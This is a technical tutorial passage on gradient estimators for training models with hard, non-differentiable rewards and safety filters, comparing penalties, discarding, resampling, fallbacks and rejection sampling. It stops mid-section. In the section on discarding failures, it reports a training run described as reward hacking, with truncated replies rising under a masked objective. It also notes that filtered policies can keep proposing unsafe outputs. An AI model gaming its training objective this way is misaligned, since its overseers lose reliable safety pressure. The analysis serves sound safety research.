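# Training with non-differentiable rewards and safety filters: gradient estimators and their bias

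## Why a hard threshold breaks ordinary gradients

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its numerical parameters in small steps to raise a score of its behaviour. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each parameter. This works well when the score varies smoothly with the parameters, but safety checks often give a score that changes abruptly. A text classifier with a cut-off marks a reply as acceptable or unacceptable, a rule check finds a forbidden string or finds none, a program passes its unit tests or fails them, and a robot arm hits the table or clears it. A reward that depends on such a verdict has a jump in it, so the usual way of computing gradients gives either zero or a result that omits the effect of the check.

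### Objectives and estimators

Most models in training produce their outputs partly at random. A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of probabilities, and a controller adds noise to its actions in order to explore. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on rewards, therefore treats the model as a probability distribution over outputs and calls it a policy. Write p(z; θ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to the output z, and R(z) for the reward that z earns after any penalties. The reward of a single output is partly luck, so the quantity to maximise is the average over everything the policy might produce:

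J(θ) = E[R(z)], with z drawn from p(z; θ).

This average, or expected value, is the objective. Its gradient usually can't be computed exactly, because the average runs over too many outputs. In practice, the Monte Carlo method is used to estimate it: draw some outputs, compute a number from each, and take the mean. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the method across fields from finance to queueing theory.

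A gradient estimator is a rule that turns random samples into an estimate of the gradient. Its bias is the difference between its average value and the true gradient of the stated objective. Its variance is the scatter of its values around their own average. The two add up in a standard identity, which Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, take as their starting point:

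mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Averaging over N independent samples divides the variance by N. It does nothing to the bias.

Backpropagation computes a neural network's gradients by working back from the final score to the parameters and multiplying the local rates of change along the way. A pass/fail check is a step function, equal to 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other. Its slope is zero on both sides and undefined at the threshold. A zero slope makes the whole product zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect how the parameters affected passing or failing. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) state in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that backpropagation alone suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters.

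### A reward with one jump

The running example has a single parameter. A policy draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The reward is z itself, minus a hard penalty λ = 10 whenever z exceeds 1:

R(z) = z − λ · 1[z > 1],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. One may think of z as a speed, where faster is better up to a limit. Plotted against z, the reward climbs to 1, drops by 10 and climbs again.

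The expected reward has no such drop. The average of z is θ, and the chance that z exceeds 1 is 1 − Φ(1 − θ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With φ for the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve,

J(θ) = θ − λ[1 − Φ(1 − θ)]

J′(θ) = 1 − λφ(1 − θ).

Moving θ slides the bell curve along the axis, and the share of it beyond the limit changes gradually. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) relies on the same fact for robots in simulation. Contact and geometric constraints make the cost jump, but the expected cost is still differentiable when the inputs are noisy.

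At θ = 0 the density φ(1) is 0.242, so the true gradient is 1 − 2.42 = −1.42, and training should lower θ. Evaluating J directly gives the same slope, since J falls from −1.457 at θ = −0.1 to −1.741 at θ = 0.1, a drop of 0.284 over a distance of 0.2.

Differentiating each sample gives a different answer. Write z = θ + ε, where ε is standard normal noise, hold ε fixed, and ask how the reward changes with θ. On either side of the limit the slope of the reward is 1, and the chance of landing exactly on the limit is zero. Every sample therefore returns +1, and so does the average. At five settings of θ the figures are:

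| θ | Chance of violation | Expected reward J | True gradient | Average per-sample derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | −1.23 | +0.46 | +1 |
| 0 | 16% | −1.59 | −1.42 | +1 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.00 | −2.99 | +1 |
| 2 | 84% | −6.41 | −1.42 | +1 |
| 4 | 99.9% | −5.99 | +0.96 | +1 |

Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and each step adds 0.1 times the estimated gradient to θ. The per-sample derivative gives an estimate of +1 at every step, so θ reaches 1 after ten steps. By then the chance of a violation has risen from 16% to 50%, and the expected reward has fallen from −1.59 to −4. Following the true gradient would instead decrease θ until it settled near −0.66.

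The missing part comes from samples that cross the threshold. When θ rises from 0 to 0.01 with the noise held fixed, every sample moves up by 0.01 and gains that much reward. But the samples that were between 0.99 and 1 cross the threshold, and each loses 10. They make up about 0.0024 of all samples, so the crossings lower the average reward by about 0.024, more than the gain of 0.01. A smaller step shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The per-sample derivative takes the step to zero for each sample separately, and in that limit no sample crosses.

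The policy hits the threshold with probability zero, but the jump there still biases the per-sample gradient. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) explains that the per-sample method swaps the order of averaging and differentiating, which is invalid when the function jumps at a place that moves with θ. The paper derives the omitted piece as a separate boundary term, which is −λφ(1 − θ) in the running example.

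### Pathwise and score-function gradients

Differentiating each sample is known as the pathwise gradient, or the reparameterisation gradient. To compute it, we write the sample as a smooth function of the parameters and some noise, z = g(ε, θ), where the distribution of the noise does not depend on θ. We then differentiate the reward through g and average the result over the noise. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) points out that this amounts to differentiating a deterministic function, so automatic differentiation software can do it with no extra work. But a programmer who samples an output, scores it and calls backpropagation gets the pathwise estimate whether or not it is valid, and the software may not raise an error. As Schulman and colleagues state it, the condition for validity is that the reward is a continuous function of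 θ for every value of the noise. The reward can still have corners. For example, replacing the hard penalty with a ramp, 10 · max(0, z − 1), gives a pathwise gradient at θ = 0 that averages 1 − 10 × 0.159 = −0.59, which is the exact gradient of the new objective.

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE or the policy gradient, never differentiates the reward. It differentiates the probability that the policy gives to each output. The gradient of the average is the sum, or integral, of R(z)∇p(z; θ) over all outputs, and since ∇p = p∇log p, this can be turned back into an average:

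∇J(θ) = E[R(z) ∇log p(z; θ)].

The procedure is to draw an output, look up its reward, and multiply that reward by the gradient of the output's log-probability, so the check can be a black box. For the normal policy, the gradient of the log-probability is z − θ, and each sample contributes R(z)(z − θ). At θ = 0, the z part of the reward contributes the average of z², which is 1. The penalty contributes −10 times the average of z · 1[z > 1]. That average is φ(1), or about 0.242, so the penalty contributes about −2.42. The total is about −1.42, which is the correct gradient.

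The score-function estimator also has a validity condition, but it applies to the policy. Mohamed and colleagues give a textbook example of failure in which the sample is drawn uniformly between 0 and θ and serves as its own reward. The true gradient is ½, but the score-function estimator averages −½ because θ changes the range of possible outputs. Normal distributions and the token probabilities of a language model avoid this problem because their parameters don't change that range. In most applications, the estimator's drawback is its variance.

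### Discrete outputs and hard rewards

In the running example, the sampling step z = θ + ε is smooth and only the reward has a hard threshold. A language model also has thresholds inside the policy, in the step that samples each token, so the problem arises even when the reward is smooth. To draw a token, a computer can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one per token, each as wide as that token's probability, then pick a random number u and take the token whose slice contains it. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the edges of the slices, but for almost every u the token stays the same. The derivative of the token is therefore zero until an edge crosses u and the token changes abruptly.

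*Gradient Estimation for Binary Latent Variables via Gradient Variance Clipping* (Kunes, Yin and colleagues, 2022) notes that the derivative of a function with respect to a discrete variable is not well defined, so the chain rule cannot be used. The objective is still smooth because the probabilities change smoothly with θ, and in principle one could compute it by summing over all outputs. But the sum would need 2^K terms for K yes/no outputs, and about 10^94 terms for a text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

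Pathwise gradients need both a differentiable sampling path and a differentiable downstream function (He and Wu, 2026, *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*). A controller that outputs continuous motor commands and faces a collision check lacks only the differentiable reward. A language model that writes essays for a smooth, learned scoring function lacks only the differentiable sampling path. One that writes code for unit tests lacks both, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. He and Wu address the sampling path with a pathwise weight for discrete variables that is exact when the downstream function is a low-degree polynomial. Their bound on the remaining bias grows with a higher derivative of that function, so it gives no guarantee when the function has a jump, as a pass/fail check does. The same caution applies to methods that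 use a substitute derivative at the sampling step.

### Wrong objective, bias and variance

When training on a hard signal goes badly, the cause may be the objective, the estimator's bias or its variance, and each needs a largely different remedy.

An exact gradient does not help if the objective is wrong. In the running example, the resting point at θ = −0.66 is only a local maximum, with an expected reward of about −1.14. The penalty stays at 10 however far z goes beyond the limit, while the reward for z keeps growing, so for large θ the objective is close to θ − 10 and grows without bound. At θ = 20, almost every output is a violation and the expected reward is 10. A run that starts at θ = 3 and follows the true gradient will keep moving further past the limit because the penalty is fixed, not because the gradient estimate is wrong.

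A less obvious version arises when training and use differ. If the noise is switched off after training, so that z = θ, the best compliant setting is θ = 1, with a reward of 1, but training on the noisy objective has led to θ = −0.66. Onoda and colleagues make this distinction for robotics, specifying that "unbiased" refers to the objective inside the simulator and that errors in transferring to the real world are a separate concern.

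A gradient estimator is biased when its average differs from the true gradient of the objective. Khajwal, Ong and Wagner (2023), in *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing*, give an example close to the one above, with reward −θ²/2 plus a bonus of 1 when θ + ε is not negative. The true gradient is −θ + φ(θ), but the pathwise estimate averages −θ. Training on the pathwise estimate therefore settles at θ = 0, where the true gradient is still 0.40, while the actual optimum is near θ = 0.37. The run appears to have converged, and more samples would only reduce the noise around the wrong point.

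When the problem is variance, the estimator is right on average, but single estimates scatter too widely to be useful. Averaging more samples reduces the scatter but takes more computation. In the running example at θ = 0, the pathwise estimate has a bias of 2.42 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 5.85 for any sample size. An unbiased estimator with variance V per sample has a lower error once the number of samples exceeds V/5.85.

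Bias and variance are hard to tell apart from a batch of estimates. The pathwise samples in the running example are biased, but they agree perfectly, so they can look accurate. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for the opposite case, where high variance looks like bias. For example, an estimator that returns 1/β with a small probability β, and 0 otherwise, has an average of exactly 1, so it can be unbiased. But with β = 0.001, a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about nine times out of ten. Steep but continuous approximations of a step behave this way because a small batch rarely contains one of their large slopes.

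Researchers disagree about how much bias matters in practice. On differentiable robotics control tasks, Onoda and colleagues combined pathwise and score-function estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance at every time step. They got strong results without testing for discontinuities, and concluded that careful control of variance often matters more than bias. Extending that conclusion to hard penalties would be rash. In the running example, the pathwise estimate has zero variance, so inverse-variance weighting would give it all the weight and return +1.

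## What the safety filter does to the training objective

When an output fails a safety check, a training program can apply a hard penalty, discard the output, draw again until one passes, or replace the output with a fixed fallback such as a refusal. These options use the same pass/fail check and may differ by only a line or two of code. But they give training different objectives, and under some of them nothing in the gradient lowers the failure rate.

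Let A equal 1 if an output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let r be the reward for the task itself. Two averages then describe the policy:

q = P(A = 1), the pass rate

m = E[r | A = 1], the average reward of the outputs that pass.

Both m and q depend on the parameters θ. Training can raise the reward by raising m, so that passing outputs get higher rewards, or by raising q, so that more outputs pass. Each gradient below is a weighted sum of ∇m and ∇q, and the weight on ∇q measures how strongly training pushes towards safety.

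A policy with three possible outputs is enough to compare the methods. Output 1 is safe, earns 1 and has probability 0.3. Output 2 is safe, earns 0 and also has probability 0.3. Output 3 is unsafe and has probability 0.4. The pass rate is therefore 0.6 and the average reward of a passing output is 0.5. The policy has one adjustable number per output, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If output i receives the score s_i and the average score is s̄, the derivative of the average with respect to logit i is

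p_i (s_i − s̄).

A logit rises if its output scores above the average and falls if it scores below.

### Penalising a failure

Suppose a failed output earns no task reward and costs a penalty λ. The objective and its gradient are

J = qm − λ(1 − q)

∇J = q∇m + (m + λ)∇q.

The score-function estimator follows this gradient without knowing q or m, as long as failures stay in the batch with a score of −λ.

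With λ = 0, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.3, and the gradient in the logits is (0.21, −0.09, −0.12). The unsafe logit falls even though failing the filter carries no added penalty, because a failed output misses the reward m that a passing one would have earned on average. With λ = 1, the average drops to −0.1 and the gradient becomes (0.33, 0.03, −0.36). The unsafe logit's gradient is now three times as large. The logit of output 2 now rises as well, because its score of 0 is above the average of −0.1.

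### Discarding a failure

Now suppose the program drops every failed output and trains on the survivors, subtracting a baseline b from their rewards. A survivor contributes (r − b)∇log p and a failure contributes nothing. Averaged over everything the policy drew, the update is

E[A(r − b)∇log p] = ∇(qm) − b∇q = q∇m + (m − b)∇q.

The first step applies the score-function identity twice, once to Ar, whose average is qm, and once to A, whose average is q. Subtracting a constant baseline b from every reward normally leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log p averages to zero over all outputs. It does not average to zero over only the outputs that pass the filter, so subtracting b from only their rewards subtracts b∇q from the expected gradient.

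The natural choice of baseline is the survivors' own mean reward, b = m. The weight on ∇q is then zero, and what remains is

q∇m = P(A = 1) ∇E[r | A = 1].

In the example, the survivors' advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the gradient is (0.15, −0.15, 0). The unsafe logit doesn't move.

The cancellation is exact in batches of any size. If an output has probability p and passes the filter, its probability conditional on passing is p/q, where q is the overall probability of passing. Therefore ∇log p = ∇log(p/q) + ∇log q, and the ∇log q term is the same for every passing output. The update weights each passing output's gradient by its reward's deviation from the mean reward of the passing outputs in the batch. These deviations sum to zero, so the shared term cancels. With k passing outputs, the remaining sum has expected value (k − 1)∇m, where m is the expected reward conditional on passing,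 so larger batches don't restore the missing pressure to raise q.

Discarding alone does not cause the problem. With b = 0 the formula gives ∇(qm), the same gradient as scoring failures 0. The identity

A(r − b) = [Ar + (1 − A)b] − b

explains what the baseline does. The bracket is a score in which every failure earns b, and the b outside it is an ordinary baseline over all samples. Discarding failures and subtracting the survivors' mean thus amounts to scoring each failure as an average success.

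An output's probability can change even when its logit stays fixed, because the softmax divides by a total that depends on every logit. Suppose the outputs start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and output 3 is unsafe. The same update raises the logit of output 1 and lowers that of output 2 by equal amounts. Because output 2 starts out more probable than output 1, the total shrinks at first, and the unsafe probability rises from 0.40 to 0.47 before it falls. In a neural network, where outputs share parameters, the failure rate can drift further in either direction.

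Such a drift occurred in an experiment on language models, with a length limit as the filter. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems with an 8K-token limit, which about 40% of replies exceeded at the start of one run. A reply that runs over has no final answer and scores 0, so the objective is the chance of finishing times the accuracy of finished replies, which is qm again. The team compared three treatments on a model with 7 billion parameters:

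- Scoring truncated replies 0 and training on them made overall accuracy rise throughout. The accuracy of finished replies fell sharply in the early steps.
- Discarding truncated replies and taking the mean of the finished ones as baseline made the accuracy of finished replies rise. The share of truncated replies rose steadily too, and overall accuracy fell.
- Discarding truncated replies but keeping their zeros in the mean gave results in between.

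The formula predicts this ordering. A mean that includes the zeros is b = qm, which leaves a weight of (1 − q)m on ∇q. When 40% of outputs fail, that is 40% of the weight under plain scoring. In the three-output example, the gradient would be (0.174, −0.126, −0.048). (The team also divided advantages by their standard deviation, which changes the weight of each prompt.) The report calls the rise in truncated replies a form of reward hacking. A simpler reading is that training optimized its new objective. Accuracy among finished replies went up, and no term in the objective discouraged longer replies.

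The masks did not help later either. With a 32K limit, which replies seldom reach, all three models were equally accurate on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and the model trained on its failures used fewer tokens. The team left the masks out of its final recipe.

Unlike an output that fails a safety check, a truncated reply may have been on its way to a correct answer, and some developers want longer replies. To encourage them, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, masked truncated replies by setting their advantage to zero when training models to write code. The more truncated replies they masked, the faster replies grew towards the limit, and performance rose quickly and then declined. To fix this, they masked only a random share of the truncated replies, and none that had begun to repeat themselves. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques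 for reasoning models, found that the same kind of mask helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens and tended to lengthen replies at 20,000. Ignoring failures can thus be useful when some of them are false alarms. If unsafe outputs were masked in the same way, the equivalent of this growth in length would be a rising rate of violations.

### Resampling until an output passes

If the program draws again after each failure and uses only the first output that passes, outputs arrive with probability p/q, and failures never arrive. The objective is the average reward of a passing output:

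J = m, ∇J = ∇m.

In the example, the gradient is (0.25, −0.25, 0). This is the discarding gradient (0.15, −0.15, 0) divided by the pass rate of 0.6, so the two point in the same direction. Discarding with the survivors' mean as baseline is therefore correct for a system that will keep filtering and resampling once deployed. Users of such a system never receive an unsafe output, and the policy loses no reward for proposing many of them.

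Resampling takes extra time because the filter needs 1/q draws on average to find one that passes. In the speed example from the first section, where any z above 1 fails, the objective under resampling is E[z | z ≤ 1]. Its derivative with respect to θ equals the variance of z among passing samples, which is positive, so training raises θ from every starting point. At θ = 0 the discarding gradient is +0.53, while the gradient with the penalty of 10 is −1.42. By θ = 4 the average passing speed has risen from −0.29 to 0.72, but only one draw in about 740 passes. Subtracting a small amount from the reward for each draw would limit how far θ rises.

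The discarding gradient is wrong if someone removes the filter after training. The objective is then qm − λ(1 − q), where λ is the harm of an unsafe output, and the discarding gradient lacks the term (m + λ)∇q. For λ = 1, the correct gradient in the three-output example is (0.33, 0.03, −0.36), and the discarding estimate differs from it by (−0.18, −0.18, 0.36). This difference is bias as defined in the first section, and it is largest on the unsafe logit.

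Games offer a direct test because their rules define in advance which moves are invalid. A program can set the logits of those moves to a huge negative number before the softmax, which lets it sample from p/q in one draw instead of resampling. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that differentiating the masked log-probabilities gives a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, with a gradient of zero on every masked logit. They trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, with four random seeds per setting. They penalized some agents for invalid moves. They trained others with a mask on the choice of units and tested these with and without the mask.

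| Map | Return, best penalty | Return, mask kept | Return, mask removed | Invalid unit choices after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasted at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps an agent without its mask spent most of the game attempting invalid moves. This fits the zero gradient, since training had not made those moves less likely. The penalty gave agents the right objective for a game without a filter, and in most settings they learned to avoid invalid moves. But on the three larger maps their exploration failed, and they found hardly any reward, far less than even the unmasked agents.

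Penalties can also suppress valid actions through shared parameters. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), making an action less likely in states where it is invalid also makes it less likely in states the agent has not yet visited where it is valid, because the states share features. In a language model, penalising a phrase in harmful replies could similarly suppress it in harmless ones.

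One tempting shortcut is to sample from the masked distribution but differentiate the unmasked log-probabilities. In a one-step problem without a baseline, this averages

E[r∇log p | A = 1] = ∇m + m∇log q = ∇(qm)/q,

which is the gradient for scoring failures 0, divided by the pass rate. It restores pressure towards safety, though it is not the gradient of the resampled objective. Huang and Ontañón found that this variant matched or beat proper masking on the three smaller maps. On the largest it took 49% of the training steps to reach a return of 40, against 18%, and its policy changed much more between updates. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports that proper masking is clearly better when agents play the full game.

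### Replacing a failure with a fallback

Many deployed systems neither resample nor show the failed output. They substitute something fixed, such as a refusal or a command to brake. If the fallback is worth c, the objective and gradient are

J = qm + (1 − q)c

∇J = q∇m + (m − c)∇q.

Passing the filter more often raises the policy's average score only if a passing output scores higher than the fallback. In the three-output example, a fallback worth 0.6 brings the average score to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. The unsafe output triggers the fallback and scores 0.6, which is above that average, so the gradient component for its logit is positive, at 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024. The full gradient is (0.138, −0.162, 0.024).

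The turning point is where the fallback equals the average score, so c = 0.3 + 0.4c, which gives c = 0.5 = m. There the gradient is (0.15, −0.15, 0), the same as from discarding filtered samples and using the survivors' mean as the baseline.

| Treatment of the unsafe output | Its score | Gradient in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | −1 | (0.33, 0.03, −0.36) |
| No reward | 0 | (0.21, −0.09, −0.12) |
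| Fallback at the turning point | 0.5 | (0.15, −0.15, 0) |
| Generous fallback | 0.6 | (0.138, −0.162, 0.024) |

The turning point moves during training because m rises as output 1 gains on output 2. Once m passes 0.6, the unsafe logit begins to fall. If the policy cannot earn 0.6 with any safe answer to a prompt, the unsafe logit never begins to fall, and the best policy for the stated objective triggers the filter every time. This can happen when a reward model scores refusals well and the question is hard. Subtracting a further amount from the reward whenever the filter triggers lowers the effective value of the fallback. In this example, any amount above 0.1 makes the unsafe logit fall from the start.

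Replacement also raises a bookkeeping question. The policy proposed one output and the filter emitted another, and the score-function estimator needs the gradient of a log-probability. The rule is to use the log-probability of what the policy proposed, with the reward of what the filter emitted. It follows from treating the filter as part of the reward. If φ(z) is the emitted output for the proposal z, the objective is the average of r(φ(z)) over proposals, and therefore

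∇J = E[r(φ(z)) ∇log p(z)].

Using the log-probability of the emitted output instead of the sampled one penalizes the wrong output. Suppose the filter replaces output 3 with output 2, which has reward 0. The correct gradient is (0.21, −0.09, −0.12), with or without a baseline. A program that logs the emitted output records output 1 in 30% of cases and output 2 in 70%. With the average reward of 0.3 as baseline, its update averages (0.21, −0.21, 0). The penalty for sampling output 3 falls on output 2, and the unsafe logit again receives no gradient. In a language model, the mistake can also produce very large gradients, because the policy may give almost no probability to a canned refusal. If the conversation continues after a refusal, the refusal belongs in the context for the next turn, but its tokens should stay out of the log-probability sum.

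*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists storing the proposed action and storing the safe action among the options for robot controllers. Storing the proposed action suits on-policy methods, which, like the score-function estimator, learn from samples of the current policy. Storing the safe action suits off-policy methods, which can learn an action's value regardless of how the action was chosen. In the paper's experiments on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty whenever the filter engaged improved training, as we would expect from the formula with the lowered fallback value.

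Treating the filter φ as part of the environment has a theoretical guarantee if the filter intervenes only when an action would lead out of the set of states from which safety is still possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rewards the proposed action a in state s with r(s, φ(s, a)). It proves that, under this condition, a policy that is optimal for this reward matches the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter. The guarantee covers only the policy and filter together, because an unsafe proposal receives the same reward as its safe replacement, and an optimal policy may therefore keep making unsafe proposals indefinitely. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) points out that a policy trained behind a filter doesn't inherit the guarantee on its own, so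 the filter has to remain in use. Filters that move an action to the nearest safe one need separate treatment, because derivatives can pass through the correction.

### Training only on accepted samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a popular way to train language models with a filter. The model generates several replies to each prompt, a check or reward model selects some of them, and ordinary supervised training raises their log-probability. Failures never enter the update, which looks like the discarding method above. The difference is that every accepted sample counts +1, with no baseline. Its average update is

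E[∇log p | A = 1] = ∇q/q = ∇log q,

so the method maximises the logarithm of the pass rate and does push away from failures. If acceptance means "safe", the example gives (0.2, 0.2, −0.4). Raising the accepted outputs lowers the rest because probabilities must sum to 1. But the task reward has dropped out, and the worthless output 2 rises as fast as output 1. If acceptance means "safe and worth 1", the gradient is (0.7, −0.3, −0.4).

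Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the exact objective for a program that draws M samples per prompt, averages over the accepted ones, and skips the prompt if there are none. If q is the prompt's pass rate, the gradient is ∇q times a weight of (1 − (1 − q)^M)/q, whereas the objective log q would have a weight of 1/q. With four samples and a pass rate of 50%, the two weights are 1.9 and 2. At a pass rate of 1% they are 3.9 and 100, because most groups of four contain no accepted sample. Drawing until a fixed number of samples pass gives log q exactly. Plain REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for passing has a weight of 1 at every pass rate. All of these objectives have the same optimum for a single prompt, but across many prompts they differ in how much weight they give the hard ones. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of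 them to the plain pass rate.

RAFT (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) draws K replies per prompt, fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward, and repeats, so the policy learns to imitate its own best-of-K choice. The paper applies this method to LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Because RAFT selects by rank, it is insensitive to the scale of the reward, but it always accepts one of the K replies. In the three-output example with K = 4, all four draws are unsafe 2.6% of the time, and RAFT would then train on the least bad of them. To work as a safety filter, it also needs an absolute threshold.

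Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) later compared training methods using a pass/fail check on mathematics answers in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on prompts drawn from about 860,000 problems, with 1,024 prompts per iteration and four answers per prompt. Their version of RAFT trains only on the correct answers, and RAFT++ adds corrections for samples that an earlier version of the policy drew. The policy-gradient methods also train on wrong answers: Reinforce scores answers +1 or −1, GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same prompt, and PPO trains a second network to supply the baseline. Accuracy is the mean over three benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

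| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT's objective here depends on how the loss is averaged. Xiong and colleagues sum the loss over all accepted answers in the batch, so a prompt with three correct answers counts three times as much as a prompt with one. On fresh samples, the average update is then proportional to ∇q, the gradient of the pass rate. The gradient of log q appears only if the program averages within each prompt first. Reinforce scores correct answers +1 and failures −1, which gives an objective of 2q − 1, whose gradient has the same direction as ∇q. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so ∇m is zero and the score for failures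 changes only the length of the gradient. RAFT and Reinforce therefore share an objective up to scale. The small gaps between them have opposite signs on the two models and more likely come from noise, clipping and the reuse of samples. In Davis and Recht's analysis, GRPO's rescaling changes the objective to one close to the arcsine of √q.

Wrong answers did matter over a longer run. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed markedly around iteration 100 and ended slightly behind. Its entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, fell much faster, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the loss of exploration. They also found that dropping groups in which every answer was wrong helped Reinforce more than any other change they tested, so not all wrong answers are useful. These results concern mathematical accuracy and provide little evidence about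 how a model trained this way would respond to prompts that invite unsafe replies.

The model learns nothing from a prompt where every sample fails, because there are no accepted samples to train on. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the policy gradient solves this problem if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a passing answer. In safety training, the engineer can often write a refusal and fine-tune the model on it directly.

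## Setting a safety penalty

The previous section treated λ as the harm of an unsafe output, but developers can rarely quantify that harm. In practice, they choose λ for its effect on the trained policy, above all on how many violations remain when training stops.

### Where training stops

In the running example the gradient is 1 − λφ(1 − θ), where φ(1 − θ) is the density of outputs right at the limit. Training can stop only where the gradient is zero:

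λφ(1 − θ) = 1.

The density is never higher than 0.399, its value at θ = 1. If λ is below 1/0.399, or about 2.51, the gradient is positive everywhere and θ grows without end. Above 2.51 there are two solutions, equally far from the limit on either side:

θ = 1 ± √(2 ln(λ/2.51)).

Training settles at the lower solution, which is a local maximum. The upper solution is unstable, and a run that starts beyond it keeps moving further into violation.

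| Penalty λ | Policy settles at θ | Violation rate there | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | nowhere | | |
| 10 | −0.66 | 4.8% | 2.66 |
| 100 | −1.72 | 0.33% | 3.72 |
| 1,000 | −2.46 | 0.03% | 4.46 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 cuts violations by a factor of about 180 and lowers average speed by 1.8. A higher penalty helps much less when the policy starts deep in the unsafe region, because few outputs lie close enough to the limit for a small change in θ to bring them back. At θ = 4 with λ = 10, the penalty contributes only −0.04 to the gradient, compared with +1 from the task reward. Moving the tipping point to θ = 7 would take a penalty of about 165 million.

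With discrete outputs, the penalty's gradient also shrinks as the unsafe output's probability approaches 1, but the task reward does not necessarily outweigh it. For the three-output policy from the previous section with λ = 10, the gradient on the unsafe output's logit is −2.52 when that output has probability 0.4. The gradient is only −0.10 when the probability is 0.99 and the two safe outputs share the rest equally. It still has the right sign because, unlike in the running example, a failed output earns no task reward.

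A large penalty also makes the gradient reinforce useful and worthless safe outputs more equally. With λ = 1, the gradient raises the logit of the useful output by 0.33 and that of the worthless one by 0.03. With λ = 10, it raises them by 1.41 and 1.11, because almost any safe output now scores far above the average. In a language model, the worthless safe output might be a blanket refusal. Large penalties also make the gradient estimate noisy when few samples incur them, and some training methods rescale rewards in a way that removes much of the difference between λ = 10 and λ = 1,000. Later sections cover both problems.

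### Hard and graded penalties

A graded penalty charges for the size of the excess, λ · max(0, z − 1). This is the ramp from the first section, whose pathwise gradient is unbiased (−0.59 at θ = 0 with λ = 10). In general,

J′(θ) = 1 − λ[1 − Φ(1 − θ)],

which is 1 minus λ times the violation rate. Every violating output contributes to this slope, however far past the limit it lies. For any λ above 1, training settles where the violation rate equals 1/λ, so λ = 10 leaves 10% and λ = 100 leaves 1%. There is no tipping point. At θ = 3, a hard penalty of 10 gives a gradient of +0.46 and the graded one gives −8.8.

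The graded penalty is a different objective from the hard penalty. For an excess of 0.01, the graded penalty is 0.1 and the hard penalty is 10. The difference is easy to miss with a single parameter, since a hard penalty of 37.5 and a graded penalty of 100 both lead to θ = −1.33. It matters when a policy can choose between exceeding the limit by 0.1 in 10% of cases and exceeding it by 2 in 1% of cases. The graded penalty favours the frequent small violations, because their average excess is 0.01 rather than 0.02. The hard penalty favours the large ones because they are rarer. The graded penalty may well be closer to the actual harm for speeding, but probably isn't for leaking a password.

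Hard and graded penalties can also be added. A hard penalty of 10 plus a graded penalty of 2 still penalizes every violation, and its gradient is negative everywhere beyond the limit. But the jump at the limit remains, so the pathwise gradient is still biased.

A graded penalty needs a measure of severity, which a forbidden-string check doesn't provide. A classifier's score can serve as one, but if the score is a probability, its slope is small where the classifier is confident. In a language model, token sampling blocks the pathwise gradient anyway, so the benefit of a graded score is that the score-function estimator penalizes severe failures more than mild ones.

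### Adjusting the penalty to a target rate

Constrained training starts from a permitted violation rate and lets the penalty follow. In the running example, the task is to maximise the average speed θ while keeping the violation rate v(θ) at or below d = 1%. The Lagrangian method combines the two into

L(θ, λ) = θ − λ(v(θ) − d),

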